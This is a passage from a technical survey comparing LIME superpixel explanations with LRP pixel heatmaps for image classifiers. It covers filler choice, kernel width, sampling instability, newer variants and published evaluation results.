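Setting hidden inputs to 1 instead of 0 changes the small network's explanation from (2.25, 1.75, −2.25) to (0, 1, 0). The first and third inputs already have the value 1, so hiding them does not change the network's output.

The package's default filler has this effect on any flat area. Replacing a patch with its own mean colour removes texture and leaves colour and brightness in place. A patch with three pixels of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 shows the consequence for two linear detectors:

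| Pixel weights | Weight with black filler | Weight with mean filler |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (brightness) | 1.5 | 0 |
| −1, 0, 1 (contrast) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Filling a superpixel with its mean colour leaves a yellow patch yellow, so LIME could give no weight to a patch that a classifier relies on entirely to recognise a lemon by its colour. Filling it with black avoids this problem but causes a similar one for black objects.

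Fillers also take the classifier outside its training data, as pixel flipping does. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) recorded the top class for 500 copies of each of 200 photographs. With grey filler, the top class was often one of a few, such as jigsaw puzzle or maze, which is understandable for pictures full of grey shapes. When a generative model painted in the gaps instead, the top classes were spread almost evenly. On 1,000 photographs, painted-in filler also made the heatmap about 200% more robust to a change from 50 to 150 superpixels, by two of the three measures of similarity. The grey pattern itself therefore influences the classifier, and some of LIME's weights reflect that influence. But if the generative model can guess a dog's missing ear from the rest of the dog, it may paint the ear back in, which makes the ear seem unimportant.

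### How close a copy has to be

The kernel decides whether LIME describes the classifier near the original image or averages over heavily altered copies. In the package, the weight of a copy with $s$ of its $d$ patches hidden is

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\big(1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d}\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad \nu = 0.25.$$

For the small network this gives weights of 1, 0.76, 0.24 and 0.0003 with zero, one, two and three inputs hidden. Refitting the eight patterns shows the effect:

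| Kernel | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 2.25 | 1.75 | −2.25 |
| Package default | 2.53 | 1.77 | −2.75 |
| Extremely narrow | 3 | 2 | −3 |

As the kernel narrows to its limit, only the original and the three patterns with one hidden input count, so each weight is the drop in the score when that input alone is hidden. Neither end of the table is more correct, since a narrow kernel describes the effect of removing a single input and a wide one describes an input's average effect across different combinations of the others.

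The formula counts hidden patches regardless of their size, so hiding one that covers half the sky counts the same as hiding one that covers an eye. The guide *Image Segmentation*, written for another LIME implementation called visualime, advises computing distances on the images themselves when patches vary greatly in size.

The choice of distance matters even more than the width. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, analyse the Euclidean distance between the lists of ones and zeros, also with a width of 0.25. Hiding a single patch then reduces a copy's weight to about $10^{-7}$, and hiding 10 of 20 patches reduces it to about $10^{-70}$. Only two random copies in 100,000 hide fewer than two of the 20 patches, so the copies have almost no influence on the fit and the ridge penalty shrinks all the patch weights toward zero. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, LIME became more stable without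 the kernel when the width was small, although Ribeiro and colleagues had expected the kernel to protect LIME from sampling noise. The cosine distance in the formula above avoids this problem, since it gives a half-hidden copy a weight of 0.50.

### Different runs, different patches

LIME samples only a tiny fraction of the possible patterns, and a different random seed selects a different fraction, which can change the weights considerably. In the small network, for example, fitting the patterns 100, 010, 001 and 111 gives weights of 1.5, 1.5 and −1.5, while fitting the other four gives 3, 2 and −3. The linear model fits its four samples perfectly in both cases, so a high $R^2$ on few samples does not show that the weights are right.

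With equal weighting, the standard error of each weight is roughly $2s/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of copies and $s$ is the typical error of the linear model. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many copies. If $s$ is 0.1, 1,000 copies give a standard error of about 0.006, which is small for a patch with a weight of 0.1. But if a probability of 0.5 is spread over 60 patches, the average weight is only about 0.008, and the order of most patches is largely due to chance.

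The ranking can also change a good deal in real networks. Tan and colleagues explained a ResNet-18 on 100 ImageNet photographs with ten seeds each. Even with more than 2,000 copies, the top 20 patches from two seeds had a Jaccard index of about 0.4, meaning they shared about 11 of the 20. *SLICE* (Bora, Terhörst and colleagues, 2024) shows a photograph of a cat in which some of the five most positive patches in one run turned negative in another.

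It is less clear how unstable the ordinary package is. Tan and colleagues obtained an $R^2$ near zero at the narrow width, which suggests that the Euclidean kernel's vanishing weights contributed to this result. Telnoff and colleagues used black filler, a Euclidean distance and no ridge penalty, and Bora and colleagues wrote their own version of LIME that sets hidden pixels to zero. Users can check their own case with little effort by repeating the explanation with several seeds and keeping only the patches that recur.

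### Versions with steadier sampling

Tan and colleagues' binomial version of LIME builds the kernel into the sampling, keeping each patch with probability $1/(1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, instead of weighting the copies afterwards. It has the same limit as LIME with the Euclidean kernel, and they report stable explanations from 200 to 400 copies at $\sigma = 0.25$. At that width, however, the method hides a given patch only about once in nine million draws. Nearly every copy would be the untouched photograph, and a regression on identical images gives the same useless answer each time. The comparison at $\sigma = 1$ is more informative because the method then hides 27% of the patches. Tan and colleagues found that it still needed fewer copies than LIME for the same stability.

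Another version in the same paper adds random noise to the image instead of hiding parts of it, so it needs no filler. In a small study in the paper, ten participants in each part rated explanations from 1 to 5. For correct predictions, LIME scored 2.96 and GLIME 3.37. For wrong ones, the scores were 2.33 and 3.42.

*SLICE* refits the linear model on 10,000 resampled versions of the data, drops every patch whose weight is positive in some fits and negative in others, and repeats this until the remaining patches keep their signs. It also blurs patches instead of blanking them, and picks the blur strength at which a linear model fits best. Bora and colleagues tested two networks on 50 images from each of two collections, with 20 runs per image, and found much higher consistency than for LIME. The selection removed every patch in only one of the 200 combinations of image and network. *Reproducibility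 Study of 'SLICE'* later confirmed the gain in consistency and added a third collection of images.

Some of this gain is built in, because the method removes the patches that change sign and the consistency measure penalises sign changes. Blurring alone accounted for most of the improvement. The blur reaches only two pixels in each direction, so a "hidden" patch stays recognisable, and its weight reflects the effect of losing fine detail rather than the whole patch. Choosing the blur by the quality of the linear fit may also favour weak blurs, since a smooth function is nearly linear over small changes.

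Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, argue that the difficulty arises when random copies rarely produce some of the values the classifier can give, which leaves the regression too little variation to fit. They instead draw from separate groups of copies and apply correction factors to keep the estimate unbiased. The filler and the patches stay the same.

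### Segments from foundation models

*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) introduces DSEG-LIME, which replaces LIME's usual segmentation with patches from Segment Anything, a large model trained to outline the objects in a picture. The outlines can overlap, for example when a door lies inside a car. DSEG-LIME arranges them in a tree and drops those smaller than 500 pixels. It explains the largest objects first and can then split the most important ones into their parts.

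Knab and colleagues compared it with four older algorithms for explaining EfficientNet-B4's predictions on 100 ImageNet photographs, using 256 copies and about 21 patches per image. Each explanation consisted of up to three patches. The second column shows how many photographs changed predicted class when those patches were removed, and the third shows how many kept their class when only those patches remained. For the ratings, 87 people scored explanations of 20 photographs on a scale from 1 to 5.

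| Segmentation | Removal changed class | Patches alone kept class | Average rating | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSEG (Segment Anything) | 72 | 77 | 4.16 | 28.5 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 3.01 | 16.1 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 1.99 | 28.6 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 3.25 | 15.9 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 2.59 | 15.7 |

DSEG has a large lead in the second column. A patch that covers the whole object removes all the evidence at once, while older algorithms cut the object into pieces and leave some visible. DSEG's explanations were also somewhat larger, at 0.17 on the paper's measure of compactness against 0.12 to 0.15 for the others, so some of the lead may come from removing more of the picture. In the third column, watershed did slightly better than DSEG. The weights varied almost equally across repeated runs under all five segmentations, with an average standard deviation of 0.010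 to 0.012.

The ratings measure how well an explanation matches people's intuition, and a cleanly outlined dog looks right whether or not the network used the whole dog. If the network recognises the dog by its ear alone, an object-level patch cannot show this unless the user goes down a level in the tree. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that explanations people find intuitive may not reflect how the model works. They also found that their method had a smaller advantage for networks with smaller input images, such as ResNet, and they expect it to help less where choosing meaningful regions takes specialist knowledge.

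## Pixel heatmaps and superpixel explanations compared

LRP and LIME both assign signed numbers to parts of an image. An LRP relevance of 0.3 is a share of the score that the network computed for the unaltered image, while a LIME weight of 0.3 estimates how much the class probability rises, on average over many altered images, when a patch is visible instead of hidden. No formula converts one number into the other, even when the two pictures look alike.

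### What grouping hides

In the small network with the input $(1, 2, 1)$ and a score of 2, hiding $x_1$ alone lowers the score to −1 and hiding $x_3$ alone raises it to 5. Hiding $x_2$ alone lowers it to 0. The first and third inputs therefore have the largest single effects. Suppose that a segmentation algorithm puts these two into one superpixel and leaves $x_2$ on its own. LIME then has only four patterns to work with:

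| Visible inputs | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 2 |
| all | 2 |

The merged patch gets a weight of 0 and $x_2$ a weight of 2. The linear model fits all four scores exactly, so $R^2$ is 1, and nothing in the explanation warns the user that the patch with no weight contains the two most influential inputs. Adding up LRP relevances over the same patches gives a different answer for each rule:

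| Method | $x_1$ and $x_3$ together | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0 | 2 |
| LRP-0 | 0 | 2 |
| alpha1-beta0 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| alpha2-beta1 | −2/3 | 8/3 |

LIME's value of zero correctly measures the effect of hiding both inputs at once, which leaves the score at 2. The LRP-0 relevances of 3 and −3 also sum to zero, but the pixel heatmap shows them separately. Alpha1-beta0 counts the positive contribution from $x_1$ and omits the negative contribution from $x_3$, while alpha2-beta1 makes the negative contribution larger in magnitude than the positive one. When an alpha-beta heatmap and a LIME explanation disagree about a patch, the propagation rule may be the cause.

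The exact match with LRP-0 is a coincidence of this grouping. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ form the patch instead, LIME gives the patch 4 and $x_3$ −2, while the summed LRP-0 relevances are 5 and −3. The scores differ because hidden neurons switch off in some of LIME's altered inputs, while LRP-0 reflects only the neurons that are active in the original input.

### Scores and probabilities

The example above explains the score, but LIME normally explains the probability after softmax, and this can change the result completely. The earlier section on class dependence gave the network a second class with the score $-h_1 + 2h_2$. In all four patterns of the table, the two class scores are both 0 or both 2, so softmax returns 0.5. LIME would therefore give both patches a weight of zero for both classes. LRP-0 still gives $x_2$ a relevance of 2 for each class, because that input raises both scores.

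This follows because the probabilities of all classes add up to 1 and a least-squares fit is linear in the outputs. If LIME uses the same copies and patches for every class, a patch's weights across all classes must therefore add up to zero. A standard LIME explanation leaves out evidence that the classes share, much as contrastive LRP does. A user with access to the scores before softmax can pass those to LIME instead of the probabilities.

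### Practical differences

| | LRP with the alpha-beta rule | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest unit | pixel | superpixel |
| Negative values | none under alpha1-beta0 if the class score is positive | yes, but the usual display leaves them out |
| Visible outlines | active contrast detectors | segment borders |
| Access needed | weights, activations and a rule for each layer type | outputs only |
| Work per image | one forward and one backward pass | about 1,000 forward passes by default |
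| Repeated run | same result | changes with the random seed |
| A second class | another backward pass | another regression on the same copies |
| Dependence on the class | weak if alpha1-beta0 runs through every layer | a separate fit for each class |

Outlines can mislead in both kinds of picture. *Playing the Network Backward* replaced the weights of nearly all convolutional and linear layers with random numbers and compared the maps before and after. On VGG-16 and the transformer ViT-B/16, the edge patterns in LIME's two maps had a correlation of 0.86, even though the randomised network had lost what it had learned. The correlations for alpha2-beta1 were 0.54 and 0.47. LIME's edges stayed similar because the segmentation depends only on the photograph. Its ranking of pixels changed much more, with a rank correlation of about 0.25 on both networks. On ResNet-50, the randomised network's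 output no longer depended on the superpixels at all, so LIME gave every patch the same value and the edges disappeared.

The methods differ greatly in speed. Dawoud, Samek and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods*, quote speeds for LRP and for occlusion, which slides a blank square across the image and records how much the output drops. LRP produced 204 explanations per second on VGG-16 and 189 on ResNet-50, compared with 2.4 and 4 for occlusion. In *Playing the Network Backward*, KernelSHAP, a close relative of LIME that weights the altered copies by a formula from game theory, took 6.7 seconds per image on ViT-B/16, compared with 0.1 seconds for alpha2-beta1. A difference of a few seconds hardly matters for one photograph, but it adds up over a collection of 50,000.

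LIME has the advantage on new architectures, such as those with attention layers, because it works on them unchanged.

### Early tests compared only pixel methods

The 2015 experiments on handwritten digits, which turned 3s into 8s, came before LIME. The first such study on photographs also came before LIME. In it, Samek and colleagues compared LRP with sensitivity and deconvolution, an older method that runs the network's filters in reverse and discards negative values. They used 5,040 images each from ImageNet, MIT Places and the scene collection SUN397. For LRP, they used alpha2-beta1 and the epsilon rule with constants of 0.01 and 100, without tuning any of them. They replaced blocks of 9 by 9 pixels in order of relevance, and the class score fell fastest on all three collections when LRP set the order. The epsilon rule did slightly better than alpha2-beta1. Deconvolution came next, and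 sensitivity did worse than a random order on SUN397.

Unlike on SUN397, the sensitivity method beat the random order on MIT Places, the dataset the network was trained on, at least for the first blocks. Samek and colleagues suggest that gradients are unreliable for images unlike the training data. If so, they could also be unreliable for the altered images in the test itself.

They also compared file sizes, reasoning that a good heatmap highlights only the relevant parts and so should compress well. As JPEG files, LRP heatmaps took 13 to 14 kilobytes and sensitivity maps took 22 to 25. By this standard, however, coarse maps would beat LRP. Dawoud and colleagues quote an average of 698 bytes for occlusion maps of VGG-16 and 1,828 bytes for LRP. File size measures how simple a heatmap is, which is useful to a reader, but not whether it is correct.

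### LIME and the alpha-beta rule on the same photographs

*Playing the Network Backward* has the most recent comparison that includes both LRP and LIME. It uses the same 565 photographs as the ViT-B/16 results given earlier, and adds LIME and two convolutional networks. LRP used the alpha2-beta1 rule throughout the network, with a stabilising constant of 0.5. LIME used 80 SLIC superpixels and the package's default filler, kernel and number of copies. The researchers tuned neither method, so comparing them is fairer than comparing alpha2-beta1 with the tuned gamma rule.

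| Measure | VGG-16, alpha2-beta1 | VGG-16, LIME | ResNet-50, alpha2-beta1 | ResNet-50, LIME | ViT-B/16, alpha2-beta1 | ViT-B/16, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of map inside object (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Pixel flipping (lower is better) | 9.49 | 12.62 | 4.71 | 5.99 | 6.97 | 7.68 |
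| Removal of square patches (lower is better) | 5.18 | 5.79 | 4.02 | 4.76 | 4.85 | 5.38 |
| Largest change under noise (lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.94 |

In the pointing game, an explanation succeeds if its highest-valued pixel lies on the object. LIME scores highest by a wide margin on all three networks, but the scoring method favors it. All pixels in its top superpixel share the same value, and the test counts a success if any of them lies on the object. With 80 superpixels on a 224 by 224 pixel image, about 630 pixels tie for LIME's highest value, while a pixel heatmap usually has only one highest pixel. KernelSHAP had the same advantage and led on ViT-B/16 with 0.96, but it lost the lead when the researchers instead drew a single pixel at random from its top region.

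Alpha2-beta1 did better than LIME in pixel flipping on every network. LIME's area under the curve, where smaller is better, was larger than alpha2-beta1's by 33% on VGG-16, 27% on ResNet-50 and 10% on the transformer. On the two convolutional networks, LIME did worse than even the plain gradient, which scored 10.96 on VGG-16 and 5.91 on ResNet-50.

LIME did better in the test that removes squares of 39 by 39 pixels. It beat the gradient on all three networks, and its gap to alpha2-beta1 fell to 12% on VGG-16 and 18% on ResNet-50 but stayed at 11% on the transformer. The size of the removed regions therefore explains some of LIME's deficit in pixel flipping, but alpha2-beta1 remained ahead even with large squares.

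All these figures are harder to interpret because the software ranked pixels by the absolute size of their scores, so it removed strong evidence against the class as early as strong evidence for it. This affects alpha2-beta1 and LIME because both assign negative values, and the published averages do not show which method it disadvantages more.

LIME's maps also changed more when the researchers added noise to the photograph, probably partly because noise can move the borders of the superpixels and partly because LIME samples randomly. The results on Pascal VOC, with 2,743 test samples, were similar. LRP rules scored highest on faithfulness, while superpixel methods were among the best in the pointing game.

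### Coarse maps, fine maps and the choice of test

*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, found no accepted standard for evaluating them and criticised authors for often picking metrics that confirm their claims. Sarpong and Commey point out that testing whether the scores add up to the output also favours some methods in advance, because any method with built-in conservation passes automatically.

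In the small network, the result of a comparison can depend on whether the tester removes single inputs or whole patches. With single inputs, removal starts with $x_1$ for LRP-0 and alpha2-beta1, and the score falls from 2 to −1. For alpha1-beta0 and LIME with the merged patch, it starts with $x_2$, and the score falls only to 0. With whole patches, removal starts with $x_2$ for all four methods and gives the same result, so this test cannot detect the difference that the first one found.

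Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, studied this problem on ImageNet photographs. Their experiments did not include LIME but did include two other perturbation methods, occlusion and RISE, which hides parts of the image with many soft random masks. Their description of the methods does not name the LRP rule, so the results are limited evidence about the alpha-beta rule. They ran the insertion and deletion tests mainly on single pixels, starting insertion from a blank image.

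| Method, on ResNet-50 | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Pointing game (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.603 | 0.071 | 80% |
| Occlusion | 0.501 | 0.088 | 84% |
| RISE | 0.642 | 0.134 | 92% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.500 | 0.059 | 82% |
| Integrated gradients, blurred | 0.550 | 0.134 | 82% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.387 | 0.101 | 89% |
| SmoothGrad, blurred | 0.565 | 0.109 | 89% |

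Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the photograph, and SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the photograph. Blurring the finished maps adds no information about the network, but it improved both maps on insertion, which adds pixels to a blank background, and made both worse on deletion, which removes pixels from the photograph. Removing a few scattered pixels can disrupt a complete photograph, but the network can't recognise anything in those pixels on a blank background. Connected regions are easier to recognise on a blank background, but removing them disrupts a complete photograph less.

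In these figures, LRP did well on both the deletion and insertion tests. It had the second-best deletion score of the eight methods in the study, and its insertion score was close to Grad-CAM's 0.616. Its pointing-game result was the lowest. Vandersmissen and Oramas also saw strong noise along the image edges in several of its ResNet-50 heatmaps, but not in those for VGG-16.

They conclude that insertion and deletion reflect opposite ideas of a good explanation, citing correlations of about −0.64 to −0.72 between the two. That conclusion may be too strong, because they computed the correlations across images for each method, and an image that the network recognises easily will keep a high score in both tests whatever the explanation. The blurring experiment is better evidence because it changes only the map.

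Changing the size of the altered region made less difference in their study. Deleting single pixels and deleting 9-by-9-pixel blocks gave rankings with a correlation of 0.89. But these blocks, at 81 pixels, are much smaller than a typical superpixel, so the result does not show that pixel removal and superpixel removal are interchangeable.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also found that a fine-grained method, LRP, and a coarse one, RISE, had the best balance of robustness, localisation and faithfulness, so coarseness alone does not determine how well a method performs. The paper keeps only the parts of an explanation that provably survive small changes to the image. On ResNet-18, removing the top certified pixels from LRP and RISE caused the steepest initial fall in confidence.

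### Pain, disgust and happiness in faces

In *Deep-learned faces of pain and emotions*, Weitz, Hassan and colleagues (2019) applied LRP and LIME to the same face classifier. They retrained VGG-Face, a face-recognition network, on about 72,000 video frames of people showing pain, disgust or happiness. A heated device on the arm caused the pain. The best version classified 67% of test images correctly and misclassified 28% of happy faces as pain.

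The LRP tests covered LRP-0, the epsilon rule and two composites with the flat rule at the pixels. In iNNvestigate, the software used for the tests, "preset A" has alpha1-beta0 in the convolutional layers and "preset B" has alpha2-beta1. LRP-0 produced a noisy picture in which a face was only roughly recognisable. The epsilon rule reduced the noise, and both composites gave clear heatmaps.

The heatmaps were easy to read, but they did not make the classifier's decision clear. With preset A, the eyes, nose and mouth were relevant for both pain and happiness. Weitz and colleagues suggest that this overlap might explain the classifier's low accuracy, but heatmaps made largely with the alpha1-beta0 rule can also look alike across classes because of the rule itself. Preset B showed slight differences between the two classes, with more negative relevance around the nostrils and under the eyebrows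 for pain.

LIME displayed the five most important superpixels. For disgust, it marked parts of the nose, and for happiness, the mouth and the area around the eyes. On pain images, it also marked patches of neck, hair and background, which Weitz and colleagues thought partly explained the classifier's errors. They found the coarse superpixels easier to read than the heatmaps, but harder to compare between faces because they varied in size and shape.

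The study compares a handful of images by eye, and it does not establish whether the network used hair. LIME always displayed five patches, however small their weights, and the ranking of minor patches can change with the random seed. LRP concentrated relevance on the face, but this does not rule out an influence from the hair. Covering the hair and recording the change in the output would have tested this directly.

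In *Identifying individual facial expressions by deconstructing a neural network*, Arbabzadah, Montavon and colleagues (2016) checked pixel heatmaps by covering parts of a face. They retrained age and gender networks to rate happiness, using 1,111 labelled faces, and made heatmaps with the alpha2-beta1 rule. The heatmaps marked the smile and teeth, the cheeks and the outline of the eyebrows. They then covered parts of one face with skin colour, to avoid creating strong new edges. Covering the mouth clearly lowered the happiness score in both networks, while covering the eyes did not lower it and sometimes raised it. One face cannot validate a method, but covering a region that a heatmap has marked is an easy way to apply pixel-level and region-level approaches to the same question.

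### Attacked images as a source of known causes

Researchers can get closer to knowing the correct explanation by changing the image themselves. Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations*, added barely perceptible noise designed to change a classifier's prediction. They divided this noise by segment and used an explanation method to pick the three segments most responsible for the new prediction. They then added the noise to the clean image in those three segments only. If the method had picked the segments that caused the change, the classifier's prediction should have changed again.

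The study compared LIME with gradient methods, not with LRP, so it is evidence about superpixels and pixel scores in general. The researchers averaged the absolute pixel scores within each segment to put the two kinds of scores on the same scale. The table shows the percentage of images whose label changed, first with SLIC superpixels and then with a grid of 16 rectangles.

| Network | LIME | Integrated gradients | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
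|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 69 / 41 | 52 / 39 | 58 / 42 | 60 / 44 |
| VGG-16 | 55 / 28 | 41 / 28 | 41 / 28 | 49 / 32 |
| ResNet-50 | 45 / 18 | 27 / 16 | 27 / 15 | 36 / 18 |
| DenseNet-161 | 38 / 14 | 22 / 13 | 23 / 12 | 19 / 9 |
| Inception v3 | 41 / 15 | 28 / 15 | 27 / 15 | 28 / 13 |

LIME was well ahead on every network with superpixels, but the methods were nearly level with rectangles. All the percentages are higher for superpixels partly because SLIC produced only about 11 segments per image, so three superpixels covered more of the image than three rectangles.

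Averaging the pixel scores within each patch may explain some of LIME's lead. A LIME weight reflects the effect of a whole patch, so a large patch can get a large weight. Averaging divides by the number of pixels, which removes this advantage from the pixel scores even though adding noise to a large patch changes more of the image. Rectangles of equal size rank in the same order by sum or by average, which fits the near tie in the rectangle results. Repeating the test with sums would show how much the averaging matters.

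LIME did poorly at explaining a model that detected singing in short excerpts of music, each divided into 20 segments by time and frequency. Noise in LIME's top three segments changed the model's answer in 32% of excerpts with singing and 41% of those without. Choosing the segments with the strongest noise worked better for almost any number of segments.

Hoedt and colleagues conclude that explanation methods often fail to find the parts of an image that matter. The experiment supports this conclusion for the noise, but the classifier's new answer can also depend on the visible content beneath the noise. For example, an attack that turns "cat" into "dog" may work only because the picture contains fur. The experiment then counts a method as wrong if it marks an undisturbed patch of fur, although hiding that patch might well change the answer.

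They also designed their attack to avoid a bias in an earlier test by Göpfert and colleagues. In that test, the noise filled one compact region, and the score depended on how many marked pixels fell inside it. This favored methods that mark whole regions, such as LIME, which did best.

### What people recognise

User studies apply a different criterion and rarely include both LRP and LIME. The LIME studies in the previous section asked people whether they trusted a classifier or liked an explanation. Dawoud and colleagues instead measured how much of an image people needed to see to name the object. Participants in an online game started with a black picture, and the next most relevant pixels appeared every four seconds. They had one minute to answer.

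The researchers tested explanations of ResNet-50 on 102 photographs from 17 classes. The LRP composite used the epsilon rule at the top of the network, alpha1-beta0 in the convolutional layers and the flat rule at the pixels. Occlusion moved a 32-by-32-pixel black square across the image. For comparison, the researchers used maps from an earlier game in which people marked the parts they thought most useful for recognising the object. In all, 76 people registered, and participants completed 3,836 rounds.

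| Order of pixels | Rounds with correct answer | Average number of pixels shown |
|---|---|---|
| Human markings | 81% | 3,007 |
| LRP | 84% | 3,332 |
| Occlusion | 75% | 3,146 |

LRP led to more correct answers than occlusion, but when occlusion worked, it often needed fewer pixels. With the human markings excluded, occlusion needed the fewest pixels for 50 of the images and LRP for 35. LRP worked especially well for aeroplanes, and occlusion did badly on rockets. The researchers looked for groups of users or images that suited one method, but found none in a sample of this size.

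The game also included a network that compares image parts with learned examples. Its maps gave the highest recognition rate, 88%, but revealed about 4,660 pixels on average.

These results show that the pixels LRP selects are informative to people, but not what the network used. A person can recognise an aeroplane from a few fragments of its outline, and LRP heatmaps tend to trace outlines. The game also showed only positive relevance, and for most images it revealed at most about 10% of the pixels. As Dawoud and colleagues acknowledge, this could hide the artefact a user is looking for, such as a copyright tag. Rank correlation with the human markings was mostly weak for LRP and often close to zero for occlusion, so people did well with pixels they would not have chosen themselves.

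### Pooling pixel scores into segments

A hybrid method can compute pixel scores once and then combine them over regions. XRAI, which Kapishnikov and colleagues introduced in 2019, computes integrated gradients and segments the image at several scales. It then repeatedly adds the segment with the most attribution per unit area to the explanation. SWAG, which Hartley and colleagues introduced in 2021, weights each superpixel by the average gradient inside it. Both methods avoid LIME's hundreds of altered images and its dependence on a random seed, but they need access to the model's gradients.

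The same approach works with LRP, and summing has the advantage that the patch relevances keep the same total as the pixel relevances. An average loses this property when patches differ in size. Absolute values also lose the sign, as the merged patch in the small network shows for LRP-0:

| Way of pooling | $x_1$ and $x_3$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 0 | 2 |
| Average of absolute values | 3 | 2 |

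The sum correctly shows that hiding the whole patch changes nothing, and the absolute values correctly show that some inputs in the patch have strong effects of their own. Displaying each patch's positive and negative totals separately, here 3 and −3, would preserve both facts. LIME cannot provide these totals unless it divides the patch further.

Garreau and Mardaoui found a link between LIME's weights and summed gradients, which suggests that, for simple and smooth classifiers, pooling could replace LIME's sampling and use much less computation.

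Pooling relevance over superpixels makes a noisy heatmap easier to read, but it cannot correct the pixel scores. If alpha1-beta0 marks both the zebra and the elephant in a heatmap for the zebra class, the superpixel sums will also mark both animals, with clean borders.
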